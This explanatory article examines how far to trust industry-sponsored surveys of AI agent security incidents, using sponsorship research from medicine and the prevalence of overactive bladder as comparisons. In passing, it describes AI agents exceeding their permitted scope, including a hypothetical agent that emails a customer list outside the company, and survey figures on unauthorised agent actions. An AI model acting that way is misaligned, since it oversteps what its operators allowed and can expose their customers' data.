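# How Much Weight to Give Industry-Sponsored Surveys of AI Risk

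## What a sponsored AI risk survey is and how it is made

A sponsored survey, also known in the trade as a commissioned survey, is one paid for by a body with a commercial interest in the result, whoever carries it out. Sponsored surveys of AI risk mostly ask people who work in IT or security whether an AI system was involved in an incident at their organisation in the past year, whether the organisation has a policy, and whether anyone there could cut off a system that misbehaved. Companies that sell AI, AI security or AI advice pay for many of these surveys, and journalists and other companies quote the results. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations affected ranges from 8% to 99%.

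Two surveys from April 2026 illustrate the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security, ran both. They covered AI agents, which are AI systems that act in other software (sending an email, changing a configuration) rather than only producing text. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), published on 16 April, found that 47% of 445 respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells a security and governance platform for AI agents, paid for that survey. Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 65% of 418 respondents had experienced agent-related incidents in the past year. Token Security, which sells identity-based security for agents, paid for the second survey.

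### Eighteen points apart

The first explanation to rule out is chance. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's figure and the population's true figure that arises only because a random draw picks some members and misses others. Its usual measure is the standard error, which for a share p among n respondents is √(p(1−p)/n). This is 2.4 percentage points for the Zenity survey, √(0.47 × 0.53 / 445), and 2.3 points for the Token survey, √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418). The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 3.3 points.

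The observed gap of 18 points is therefore about 5.4 standard errors. If two random samples from the same population answered the same question, a gap this large would occur less than once in ten million tries. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 11 to 25 points.

This calculation generously assumes that both surveys used random samples, and there is no sign that either did. If one survey's invitation happened to reach more people at large companies, or more people who already worried about agents, the figures would differ for a reason that the formula ignores and that adding respondents would not fix. The calculation therefore shows that something other than chance in random sampling separated the surveys, and there are several possible explanations.

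| | Zenity survey | Token Security survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting an incident | 47% | 65% |
| Responses | 445 | 418 |
| Fieldwork | September and November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Event, as later summaries put it | Security incident involving an AI agent | Security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow |
| What the sponsor sells | Control of what agents do while running | Discovery of agents and control of their access |

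The wording in the table comes from two later write-ups, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) and Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Both are paraphrases, and the questionnaires may have included definitions or examples that they omit. Taken at face value, "or autonomous workflow" in Token's wording broadens the question. One respondent might consider a scripted process that moves files overnight an autonomous workflow, while another might consider it ordinary automation. The first would have reason to count it only under Token's wording.

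A survey's date can also affect how many incidents it finds. Respondents in September 2025 were looking back to September 2024, while those in January 2026 were looking back to January 2025, over a period when companies were adding agents fast. Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, has said that many organisations would have claimed few agents or none a year earlier. If he is roughly right, the later survey should find more incidents regardless of who pays for it.

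Isolating the sponsor's effect would require two surveys that differed only in who paid. These two surveys also differed in questionnaire, recruitment and weeks of fieldwork, so the sponsor could account for anything from none to most of the 18-point gap.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Both headline figures are presented as prevalences, the share of a stated population that has a stated condition in a stated period. The period is the past year and the condition is roughly clear, but the population is less clear. CSA's announcements use "respondents" and "organizations" interchangeably, but 445 people answered, not 445 organisations. Two colleagues at one bank could each report the same incident, and the bank would count twice.

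The base is the group of respondents on which a percentage is calculated, and changing it can change the figure even when the answers stay the same. Respondents whose organisations use no agents can hardly have had an agent incident, so including them in the base lowers the figure. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), the report of another CSA survey, this one for the security company Aembit, gives the share with no agents as 18%. If the Zenity sample contained the same share, and CSA counted those respondents in its 47%, the figure among organisations that do use agents would be about 57%, more than halfway to Token's 65%. This is a supposition, because CSA does not say in its two announcements how it treated organisations without agents.

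A base can also change after publication. In its announcement of the Token survey, CSA reported data exposure at 61%, financial losses at 35%, and no respondents with zero business impact. Those figures only make sense if CSA calculated them among the 65% of respondents who had had an incident, since the other 35% would have reported no impact. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* states that base correctly. Across the whole sample, about 40% had data exposure (61% of 65%) and about 23% had financial losses (35% of 65%).

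Token Security's own marketing is less precise about the survey's figures. Its *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) gives the figure as 61% "of incidents", which is yet another quantity, because one organisation can have many incidents. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on the company's site arguing that agents belong on the board's agenda, says one in three enterprises reported financial losses. The survey supports fewer than one in four, and only if its respondents are representative of enterprises in general. People easily drop the base of a percentage when they copy it from one document to another, and the version without the qualifier is usually more striking, so there is no need to suspect bad faith.

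### From commission to citation

A sponsored survey begins when a sponsor buys it. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) offers companies "Survey Sponsorship", inviting them to explore "a topic of your choice" and promising insights tailored to their needs. On the same page, CSA offers sponsorship of its research papers with an assurance that the content stays unbiased and independent, but it gives no such assurance for surveys. The sponsor decides the most at this step, because it chooses whether a survey happens and what it is about.

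Demand for sponsored surveys seems to be strong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced a survey on securing agents for Strata Identity in February, the Aembit report followed in March, and the Zenity and Token surveys came out in April. All four sponsors sell ways to control what agents can access or do.

The sponsor and CSA then write the questionnaire together. CSA discloses, in almost identical words for Zenity, Token Security and Aembit, that the sponsor financed the project and co-developed the questionnaire with CSA's research analysts. The disclosure is better than many, but it does not specify who proposed which question or who had final approval. Small choices at this stage can greatly affect the results. In *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire open online in November 2026, question 18 covers "a security incident or near-miss" and offers five answers: a confirmed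 incident, a near miss, none known, unsure because of limited visibility, and a definite no. Offering only yes and no would produce a different number from the same people, as would adding the near misses to the incidents.

Most of these surveys give the least detail about how they recruited respondents. A sampling frame is the list or pool from which a survey draws its respondents, such as a national register of businesses. Many commercial surveys instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who were not drawn at random but volunteered to take surveys, usually for payment. Baron gives the month of the Aembit survey, the mode (online) and the count (228 IT and security professionals, from organisations "of various sizes and locations"), but no sampling frame, response rate or margin of error. CSA's announcements of the Zenity and Token surveys describe their respondents in the same terms.

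CSA's invitations offered prizes for taking part in its surveys. *Cloud Security and AI Trends Survey* (Rempe, 2025), a post in CSA's online community, offered members the chance to win $50 gift cards, AirPods and exam vouchers for completing an earlier survey. *The Age of Autonomous Action*, a CSA questionnaire page from January 2026, offered fifty $10 gift cards and a pair of AirPods Pro by lottery. It was probably the form that respondents to the Token survey filled in, because its date and subjects (how companies create and retire agents, how they find unsanctioned ones, and what limits they set) closely match that survey. *Managing Access and Risk in AI-Enabled Environments* offered the same prizes and appears to be the form for the Aembit survey.

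An open page of this kind is less controlled than a panel. Anyone who comes across the link can answer, and nobody knows how many people saw it, so no response rate can be calculated. CSA also told participants to expect about 29 questions in five minutes, or about ten seconds each. That is enough time to state one's job title, but not much time to work out whether anything that happened in a large company over the past twelve months was a security incident involving an agent.

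CSA was also the fielding organisation, the body that puts the questions to respondents. The period in which they answer is called fieldwork. The fielding organisation is often a different company from the sponsor, and often a hired research firm. For *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the identity-software company Okta commissioned a firm called Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers. The fielding organisation normally opens and closes the survey, though sponsors may follow its progress. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also regularly produces sponsored surveys. In a 2021 offer, its *Analyst Program* promised sponsors at least six weeks of fieldwork and regular updates on the number of responses.

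CSA claims sole responsibility for analysis, disclosing each time that its research analysts performed the data analysis and interpretation. This is a real safeguard, since a sponsor that does not handle the data cannot quietly drop inconvenient respondents. But analysts can only work with answers to the questions that were asked, and they still have to decide how to group those answers. A finding can also change in the write-up without the sponsor touching the data. Baron found that 32% of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a human's. The remaining 68% includes everyone who chose any lesser answer. The body of the report describes them as unable to make the distinction very clearly, but the executive summary drops "very" and says that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" the two.

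Baron also concludes that organisations should strengthen identity-centric controls for agents. Aembit sells such controls. The most likely explanation is innocent. A questionnaire about identity will produce findings, and then recommendations, about identity, so the initial choice of topic largely determined the conclusion.

Some organisations that run these surveys also show the sponsor a draft. SANS's 2021 terms let sponsors review the draft paper and the survey results before the final version. CSA does not say in its announcements whether Zenity or Token Security could do the same.

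CSA and the sponsor produce the press release together. Each of the two April releases quotes Hillary Baron of CSA and the sponsor's chief executive, and each lists one press contact for CSA and one for the sponsor. Ben Kliger of Zenity said that the risk lies in what agents do once they are running. Apelblat of Token Security said that agents are a new type of identity and that older controls do not work on them. The releases came out five days apart and CSA conducted the research for both, but the two executives gave different diagnoses, each matching the product of the speaker's company.

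Once a survey is released, nobody controls how its findings are reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* rounded 65% up to two thirds and described the research as "conducted alongside Token Security", which is true but does not tell the reader who paid. PointGuard AI's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, from a competing seller of agent security, repeats the 65% and credits only CSA. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* names both CSA and Token Security, then uses the figure to promote Kiteworks' own data gateway. Zenity's *Securing Enterprise AI in Practice*, an advertisement for a webinar, attributes the 47% to "CSA's April 2026 AI Agent Security Survey" without mentioning that Zenity paid for it. CSA also left out Zenity when it repeated the figure on its own site in May.

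As a result, a reader may see the same figure three or four times, from companies that appear unrelated, even though it rests on one set of 418 answers. Anyone who wants to know who paid for the survey has to go back to the original release or report.

### Who gains from which answer

Companies that sell protection gain from high incident figures, and they and their suppliers say so in writing. CyberEdge is a research firm that runs surveys for several security vendors at once. Its sales page, *Multi-vendor Survey Report*, lists "validating the need for your product or service category" among the benefits of sponsorship. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Report* recommends that security leaders use the CSA findings to argue internally for spending on agent security. AvePoint, which sells data protection and governance software, has a higher figure than either CSA sponsor. SecureWorld's *Your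 Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* quotes AvePoint's chief risk officer as saying that 88% of organisations had an agentic AI security incident in the past year.

Such a seller also benefits from findings of high adoption and weak controls, because nobody buys protection for a technology they do not use or protection they already have. The Zenity release includes a high incident figure and both of these findings. Alongside the 47%, CSA reported that at 43% of organisations more than half of employees use agents regularly, and that only 13% feel highly prepared for coming AI regulation.

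Companies that sell AI or have built it into their own services, by contrast, gain from low incident figures, preferably next to high figures for adoption and satisfaction, because every reported incident gives customers a reason to delay or regulators a reason to ask questions. Consultancies gain from a finding that the risk is serious and most organisations are not ready, since a client who faces little risk, or already has a serious risk under control, doesn't need advice. This account of AI companies and consultancies is based on what they sell, so the evidence for it is thinner than for security vendors, who state their reasons openly.

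Many sponsors fit more than one description. A large cloud company may sell both AI models and the tools to secure them, and would benefit most from a survey that found incidents to be common among other companies' customers. Some sponsors may care less about the findings than about getting contact details of possible buyers. The SANS Institute's *2024 Multicloud Security Survey* (2024) guaranteed sponsors at every level 500 of these leads, regardless of what the survey found.

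The organisation that fields the survey also has conflicting interests. CSA's name is worth paying for only while readers trust it, so CSA has a reason to do the work honestly. But it also wants Zenity and Token Security to sponsor again next year, and a survey that found agent incidents to be rare would do little to promote the service.

None of this proves that any given figure is wrong, since the true number may also be high. But the sponsors' interests do matter when reading the two April surveys, because Zenity and Token Security both sell protection and gain from a high figure. If funding biased the results at all, it most likely raised both. Readers could not work out the size of that shared bias from the 18-point gap between the surveys, or remove it by averaging them.

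## Evidence that funding shifts findings

The sponsorship effect is the difference in findings caused by who funded the study. The two April surveys cannot reveal it because too much else differed between them. With hundreds of studies on similar questions, researchers can sort them by funder and see whether the groups' findings differ. This approach suits medicine because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and trials in one area are often similar enough to pool. Researchers have been making such comparisons for about 25 years.

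### Drug and device studies

The main summary of that work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. The team found 75 papers that had already compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials. The team pooled their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of company-funded studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so 1 means no difference.

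| Feature | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

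Company-funded studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harms, too few to settle whether funding affects those findings.

In company-funded studies, the conclusions matched the results about a sixth less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). This deserves more attention than it usually gets, because someone who reads only the conclusions will tend to get a more favorable impression than the data support. In a small example of the same problem, the executive summary of the Aembit survey report dropped the word "very" from a finding.

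The Cochrane team checked whether companies run sloppier trials, using the standard criteria for risk of bias. These include whether the investigators assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, kept track of everyone, and reported all the outcomes they had measured. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on all of these, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The team concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. This matters in the dispute over whether readers should still care who paid for a study once they know its methods.

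Such a bias could enter before any of those checks apply, when a company chooses which drug to test, against which rival, at what dose and for which outcome. Some of this influence would not be bias in the ordinary sense, because a company that paid only for trials of its most promising drugs would get more good results than a university that tested everything, even if both were honest. The Cochrane comparison can't fully separate that kind of selection from distortion.

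Surveys benefit from a large sample, careful fieldwork and an analyst who has no contact with the sponsor. But company-funded trials already pass equivalent checks, so these safeguards may not be enough to prevent funding from shifting a survey's findings.

### What a risk ratio of 1.27 means

The 1.27 ratio measures how often studies came out in the sponsor's favour, not by how much. It doesn't mean that sponsors exaggerate by 27%, so there is no basis for dividing a sponsored figure by 1.27, which would reduce Token Security's 65% to 51%.

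Suppose that 55% of trials without company money favour the product. A ratio of 1.27 then implies that about 70% of company-funded trials do. Very different situations could produce those two percentages. Every company-funded trial might be slightly biased. If a trial counts as favourable when its estimated benefit is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, raising every estimate by about 0.4 standard errors would increase the share from 55% to 70%. Alternatively, the trials themselves might be unbiased, but companies might leave just under half of their unfavourable trials unpublished. This is selective release, which means publishing or withholding findings because of what they show. Or most trials might be unbiased, while companies grossly distort a third of those that would otherwise have been unfavourable.

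The ratio is the same in all three cases, but a reader should treat the results differently in each. In the first, a reader should discount every sponsored result slightly. In the second, the published results are accurate, but others are missing. In the third, most sponsored results need no discount and a few are worthless.

The Cochrane team looked for evidence on the size of effects. Nineteen papers reported on it, but too differently for the team to pool them, and the findings were inconsistent. So even the largest review in medicine provides no general figure for how much sponsorship changes an estimate.

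The ratio puts a rough limit on how many favourable findings funding could explain. Even if funding caused the whole difference, 55 of every 70 favourable company-funded trials, or roughly four in five, would have been favourable anyway.

Some studies report odds ratios, which make differences look larger than risk ratios do. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that companies funded alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials that companies funded jointly with others (80%). The odds of a favourable result are the favourable trials divided by the unfavourable ones, 279/24 in the first group and 85/21 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. The risk ratio is 1.15, meaning that favourable results were 1.15 times as common in the first group, but a casual reader would take the odds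 ratio to mean they were almost three times as common. The trials were all heavily cited, and positive findings may attract more citations, so neither ratio describes trials in general.

### Other studies, including a contrary one

Cost-effectiveness studies are somewhat more like surveys than trials are, because researchers have to choose more of the assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews such studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the statin was good value. The sponsored estimates were also more likely to fall below $50,000 per unit of health gained, a common cut-off for what is worth paying. The gap was most striking for preventing a first heart attack or stroke rather than a repeat. The review thus found that estimates differed by funder as well as conclusions, and differences in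 estimates are the kind of evidence the Cochrane team could not pool.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports a much more extreme ratio for reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsorship, a risk ratio of 17 (95% interval 2.3 to 127). Some of the 23 did not disclose any funding. When the comparison includes only the ten with government or non-profit money, the ratio falls to 7.5 and the interval almost reaches 1. With only four sponsored reviews, one different result would have changed the ratio a lot. The more useful finding is that sponsored and unsponsored reviews had about the same ratings for risk of bias, as with drug trials.

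By contrast, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger benefits in animal studies that companies did not pay for. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although the confidence interval for this comparison just includes no difference.

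The effects may be smaller because a company testing a drug on animals uses the results to decide whether to spend far more on testing it in people, so misleading results could cost it money. The company has less reason for restraint when the results are for customers. If this is right, how a sponsor intends to use a finding matters as much as its industry. A security vendor surveying its customers to decide what to build would want the true incident rate, while a vendor seeking a headline for a product launch would have less reason to care about accuracy.

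### How common is an overactive bladder?

An industry-sponsored survey of how many organisations have a problem is less like a drug trial than like a survey of how many people have a condition, paid for by a company that sells the treatment. Overactive bladder is a good example because it has no simple laboratory test, so researchers rely largely on what people tell them. In 2002 the International Continence Society, a professional body, defined it as a sudden strong need to urinate (urgency), with or without leakage, usually with frequent urination by day and by night, and with no infection or other obvious cause.

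For years, people quoted a figure of one in six for the share of adults with an overactive bladder. It came mainly from two telephone surveys. *How widespread are the symptoms of an overactive bladder* (Milsom et al., 2001) reported symptoms in 16.6% of 16,776 people aged 40 and over in six European countries. *Prevalence and burden of overactive bladder in the United States* (Stewart et al., 2002) reported a prevalence of 16.5% among 5,204 American adults.

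Tikkinen, Tammela and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Prevalence of Overactive Bladder Overestimated?*, found a prevalence of about 8%, roughly half that figure. The rate was 6.5% among men and 9.3% among women. They mailed a questionnaire to 6,000 people aged 18 to 79, chosen at random from Finland's population register. After a reminder and a second questionnaire, 62.4% had responded.

A fourth survey, EPIC, falls in between. *Population-based survey of urinary incontinence, overactive bladder* (2006) reports a prevalence of 11.8% among 19,165 adults in Canada and four European countries.

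| | Europe | United States | EPIC | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 16.6% | 16.5% | 11.8% | About 8% |
| Least that counted as a case | Any one of frequency, urgency or urge incontinence | Urgency four times in four weeks, plus frequency or a coping habit | Urgency | Urgency "often" or "always" |
| Period asked about | Not defined | Four weeks | Not defined | Two weeks |
| Ages | 40 and over | 18 and over | 18 and over | 18 to 79 |
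| Response rate | Not reported | 45% or 57% | 33% | 62% |

The American survey has two response rates because the base of the rate depends on how many of the people who didn't take part would have been ineligible.

The difference in definitions explains more of the gap than any other factor. In the European survey, someone who urinated nine times a day and had no other complaint counted as a case. Only 54% of the cases reported any urgency, the one symptom that the 2002 definition requires. Tikkinen and colleagues pointed out that counting only those people would lower the survey's estimate from 16.6% to about 9%. They also noted that 9% would still be too high for adults in general, because the condition becomes more common with age and the survey left out everyone under 40.

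Even when a definition requires urgency, prevalence figures can vary widely, since people can have urgency daily or twice a year. Tikkinen, Ala-Lipasti and colleagues reported in *Bother and Impact of Urinary Urgency and Urgency Incontinence* that 56% of respondents to the Finnish questionnaire had urgency at least rarely, while 8% had urgency that bothered them moderately or more. Both figures come from the same people's answers to the same questionnaire, so a researcher who wanted a high number could have reported one seven times as large without changing any answers.

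Exclusions mattered much less. Before the Finnish team excluded people with infections, certain cancers, pregnancies and other possible explanations for urgency, the rate was 7.0% for men and 10.3% for women, so the exclusions lowered each rate by a percentage point or less. The American survey's list of exclusions was, if anything, longer, yet its figure was twice as high.

Non-response bias is error caused by differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't on what the survey measures. In Finland, people who replied only after a reminder had fewer symptoms than those who replied at first. The team adjusted its figures on the assumption that people who never replied resembled the late repliers. This lowered the figure from 7.3% to 6.5% for men and from 9.7% to 9.3% for women. The correction is modest, though it might be larger in a survey that only a third of people answer.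 Across surveys, response rates are only weakly linked to prevalence. In the Finnish team's comparison of eight surveys, the highest response rate was 67%, on the Taiwanese islands of Matsu, where the prevalence was 17%. EPIC had the lowest response rate and tied with a Japanese survey for the second-lowest prevalence.

The title of the Finnish paper asks a fair question. The paper concludes that vague criteria, unrepresentative ages and low participation inflated earlier estimates, but its case is stronger for the first two causes than for the third.

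Stewart and colleagues openly described another problem with the American survey. Before the main fieldwork, they tested their telephone interview on 254 people around Baltimore, whom clinicians then assessed. The interview identified 61% of the people whom the clinicians diagnosed with the condition. It also recorded 9% of those without the condition as having it, which is its false-positive rate.

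If the true prevalence is p, an interview with those error rates will count a share of 0.61p + 0.09(1 − p) of people as having the condition. The survey found 16.5%, which implies a true prevalence of 14.4%. On these numbers, nearly half of the people the survey counted did not have the condition, but the people it missed mostly made up for them. This supports Stewart and colleagues' argument that the two kinds of error would tend to balance.

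The balance is fragile, however, because the 91% comes from only 147 people without the condition. Sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% interval of about 86% to 96%. The true prevalence would be about 6% at the lower end of that interval and about 21% at the upper end. The team refined the interview after this trial, so the final version may have done better, but a validation study of this size is too small to distinguish the Finnish answer from the American one.

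### Who paid for the bladder surveys

The funding statements do not support the conclusion that drug companies paid for the high figures and independent academics found the low one, as the account so far seems to suggest.

Pharmacia, which sold the overactive bladder drug tolterodine, paid for the American survey, and two of the survey's eight authors worked for the company. *Clinical Impact of Overactive Bladder* (Nitti, 2002) reports that Pharmacia also sponsored the European survey. Pfizer bought Pharmacia in 2003 and later paid for EPIC. *Prevalence, Symptom Bother, and Healthcare Seeking Among Individuals with Overactive Bladder*, by Milsom, Irwin and colleagues, discloses this funding, and two Pfizer employees were among its authors. Pfizer had reason to want a high figure, but EPIC's figure for people aged 40 and over was 13.9%, below the 16.6% of the earlier European survey.

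Pfizer also helped fund the Finnish research. Two other papers from the same mailed survey, Tikkinen et al. (2009) and the one on bother, list grants from the local hospital district and Pfizer. Both state that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing.

Drug companies therefore appear to have funded all four surveys. Without an independently funded group for comparison, nobody can attribute the gap between 8% and 16.6% to funding. The surveys do differ in how much control the company had. The lowest figure came from researchers who took company money but worked without the company's involvement, while company employees helped write up the American survey and EPIC. This pattern could reflect company control, but it could also be coincidence, since the four surveys also differ in country, age range and wording.

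In *Does the Imprecise Definition of Overactive Bladder Serve Commercial Rather than Patient Interests?*, Tikkinen and Auvinen (2012) extended the argument from the surveys to the definition. Tikkinen told Medical Xpress (2012) that the vague wording was probably useful to the industry because it helped one medicine reach many patients. However, a professional society wrote the definition, not the companies, and its requirement of urgency would have nearly halved the earlier European figure.

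Paul Abrams, the first author of the society's definition, was also an author on the European survey, the American survey and EPIC. This is weak evidence of influence, because a small specialty has few experts and the same people often work on several projects. But the overlap does mean that the definition was less independent of the sponsored surveys than the word "society" suggests.

The European and American surveys, which had the same sponsor, clearly reinforced each other. Nitti, writing for urologists, described them as reaching similar conclusions, with an overall prevalence of 16% to 17%, and argued that earlier work had grossly underestimated the problem. But their close agreement was partly luck. The European survey covered only people over 40 and counted any single symptom, while the American survey included young adults and required urgency plus something else. With the American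 age range and definition, the European figure would almost certainly have been lower.

The Finnish figure has not been generally accepted either. *Prevalence and trends in overactive bladder among men in the United States* lists estimates of 8% for American men, 20% for American women, 16.8% for Austria and 23.9% for China. Estimates still depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, even after two decades of surveys, many with far better samples than any survey in the AI field.

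### What carries over to AI surveys

Company-funded medical research tends to favour its sponsor, even when it passes the usual quality checks. Sponsors probably influence the findings by choosing the question, the threshold and what to publish, and the sponsor of an AI survey can do this at least as easily. AI surveys therefore probably favour their sponsors too, so those paid for by security vendors would tend to report more incidents and weaker controls.

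The size of the funding effect in trials does not carry over to prevalence surveys, partly because the same mistake affects the two differently. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients and 10% of treated patients in a trial have some symptom, and that the questionnaire also records it in one in ten people who do not have it. The trial will find 28% and 19%, so the difference between the groups, which is what the trial is meant to measure, shrinks only from ten points to nine. A survey that uses the same questionnaire to measure how common the symptom is among the treated patients will report 19% when the truth is 10%. Similarly, a survey of how many firms had an AI incident has no comparison group to offset much of the error, so a loose definition directly inflates the headline figure.

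Drug trials also have safeguards. Investigators generally register a trial before it starts and publicly state its main outcome. They write a protocol and a statistical analysis plan, and they submit the results to peer review. Of the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 359 had a full protocol available and 336 had a statistical analysis plan. Most AI surveys have no public registration, protocol or peer review, so a reader who sees that 47% of organisations had an agent incident cannot tell whether the researchers always planned to lead with that question or picked it from thirty because the result suited them.

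These safeguards do not eliminate the sponsorship effect. Trials with an available protocol favoured the sponsor 90% of the time and those without one 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A protocol lets outsiders notice if investigators switched outcomes partway through, but the sponsor can still choose a flattering question at the start. Still, removing the safeguards can only give a sponsor more room to influence the result, so the typical sponsorship effect seems likely to be larger in AI surveys than in drug trials. How much larger is unknown. Someone could try to repeat the medical comparisons on AI surveys, but this would be hard because the surveys rarely repeat a question and people who cite a figure often leave out the sponsor's name.

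AI surveys also lack a good outside check. Analysts can eventually compare a party's election polls with the vote count, and the bladder researchers could send respondents to a clinician. To check a survey of AI incidents in a similar way, investigators would have to visit a random sample of the responding companies and compare their logs with their survey answers. This would be expensive, and few companies would allow it.

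The bladder surveys are a better guide than the trials to what can go wrong in surveys of AI incidents. Like those surveys, they depend on what respondents report, and the mild cases probably far outnumber the severe ones. An agent that once opened a folder it shouldn't have is a mild case, like a Finnish respondent who "rarely" feels a sudden urge. Whether a survey counts that agent could affect the final percentage more than anything else about the survey, including who paid for it. In most sponsored surveys, the sponsor has a say in the wording that determines whether such cases count.

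## How question wording and incident definitions move the figure

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed one question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a regular survey of American firms, and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. The Bureau does not sell AI, AI security or AI advice, so this example shows how wording can change a result even when no sponsor has a stake in it.

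Until October, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". From November, it asked about use in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose marketing team writes adverts with a chatbot could honestly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the seven-point rise between October and November could be real growth. But under the old question the figure had grown from about 7% in early 2025 to 10% in October, less than half a point a month, so growth can explain very little of the rise.

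The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the American figures with European ones. In the main European survey, which covers 32 countries, firms see a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. Of the EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production and 35% use it in marketing and sales.

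If that relationship held in the US, the 7% from early 2025 would correspond to about 34% using AI for any purpose, twice the result from the new question. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that dropping those firms from the American data makes little difference. They suspect the gap arises because the European survey lists specific technologies. A manager who says no to a general question about AI may say yes on reading "speech recognition", and two Census supplements that asked about more technologies or more business functions did record higher adoption. Alternatively, American firms with AI may be more likely than European ones to use it in production, in which case the European ratio wouldn't apply to the US.

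Surveys of American workers suggested that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census figure for firms was 5% to 7%. Several early papers cited the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through companies. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that the disconnect was mostly illusory, a result of one narrow phrase in the Census question.

The consultancy McKinsey's series on AI use has a similar problem. IDM's *McKinsey*, a news report on the 2025 edition, describes an upward trend from 20% of organisations in 2017 to 88%. But Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, disclose in a note that McKinsey has used four definitions since 2017. That year, an organisation counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 it only had to have built one AI capability into a process or product, and the figure was 47%. Some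 of the increase between those two years was surely real, but nobody can tell how much.

### A ladder of incident definitions

Asking about AI incidents is harder than asking about AI use, because people disagree more about what an incident is. Suppose an AI agent at an insurance company is tidying up files and decides to email a customer list to an outside address. How the episode ends determines which surveys would count it:

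- Unexpected behaviour: the agent drafts the email, which nobody asked for.
- Near miss: a filter blocks the email on its way out.
- Suspected incident: an email left the company, but the logs don't show what was attached.
- Confirmed security incident: the list reached the outside address.
- Harm: a fraudster uses the list to steal from customers.

An even looser category, any loss from an "AI-related risk", doesn't require the agent to do anything wrong. The insurer could qualify if it paid a fine because its paperwork did not meet a new AI law.

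Surveys define AI incidents more or less strictly. At the strict end, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) both present a survey that McKinsey and the AI Index ran together. Stanford HAI cites a definition of harm from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The agent security gap*, from the technology news site VentureBeat, separates confirmed incidents from near misses. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* describes a survey that makes the same distinction, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the vendor Cequence Security. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers a survey by the vendor Salt Security that includes suspected incidents. SailPoint, which sells identity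 security, asked in 2025 about unintended actions by agents. At the loose end, the consultancy EY (2025) asked executives about financial losses.

| What counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (OECD definition cited) | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 8% |
| Confirmed agent security incident | VentureBeat | 18% |
| Agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | EMA for Cequence | 29% |
| Unauthorised agent operations, reported or suspected | Salt Security | 50% |
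| Confirmed incident or near miss | VentureBeat | 54% |
| Agent acted out of scope, with or without impact | EMA for Cequence | 65% |
| Unintended action by an agent | SailPoint | 80% |
| Financial loss from an AI-related risk | EY | 99% |

The figures rise as the definition loosens, but these surveys also differ in their dates, respondents and sponsors, so the table can't show how much of the rise is due to definitions. Comparisons within a single survey are better evidence, because the same people gave both answers.

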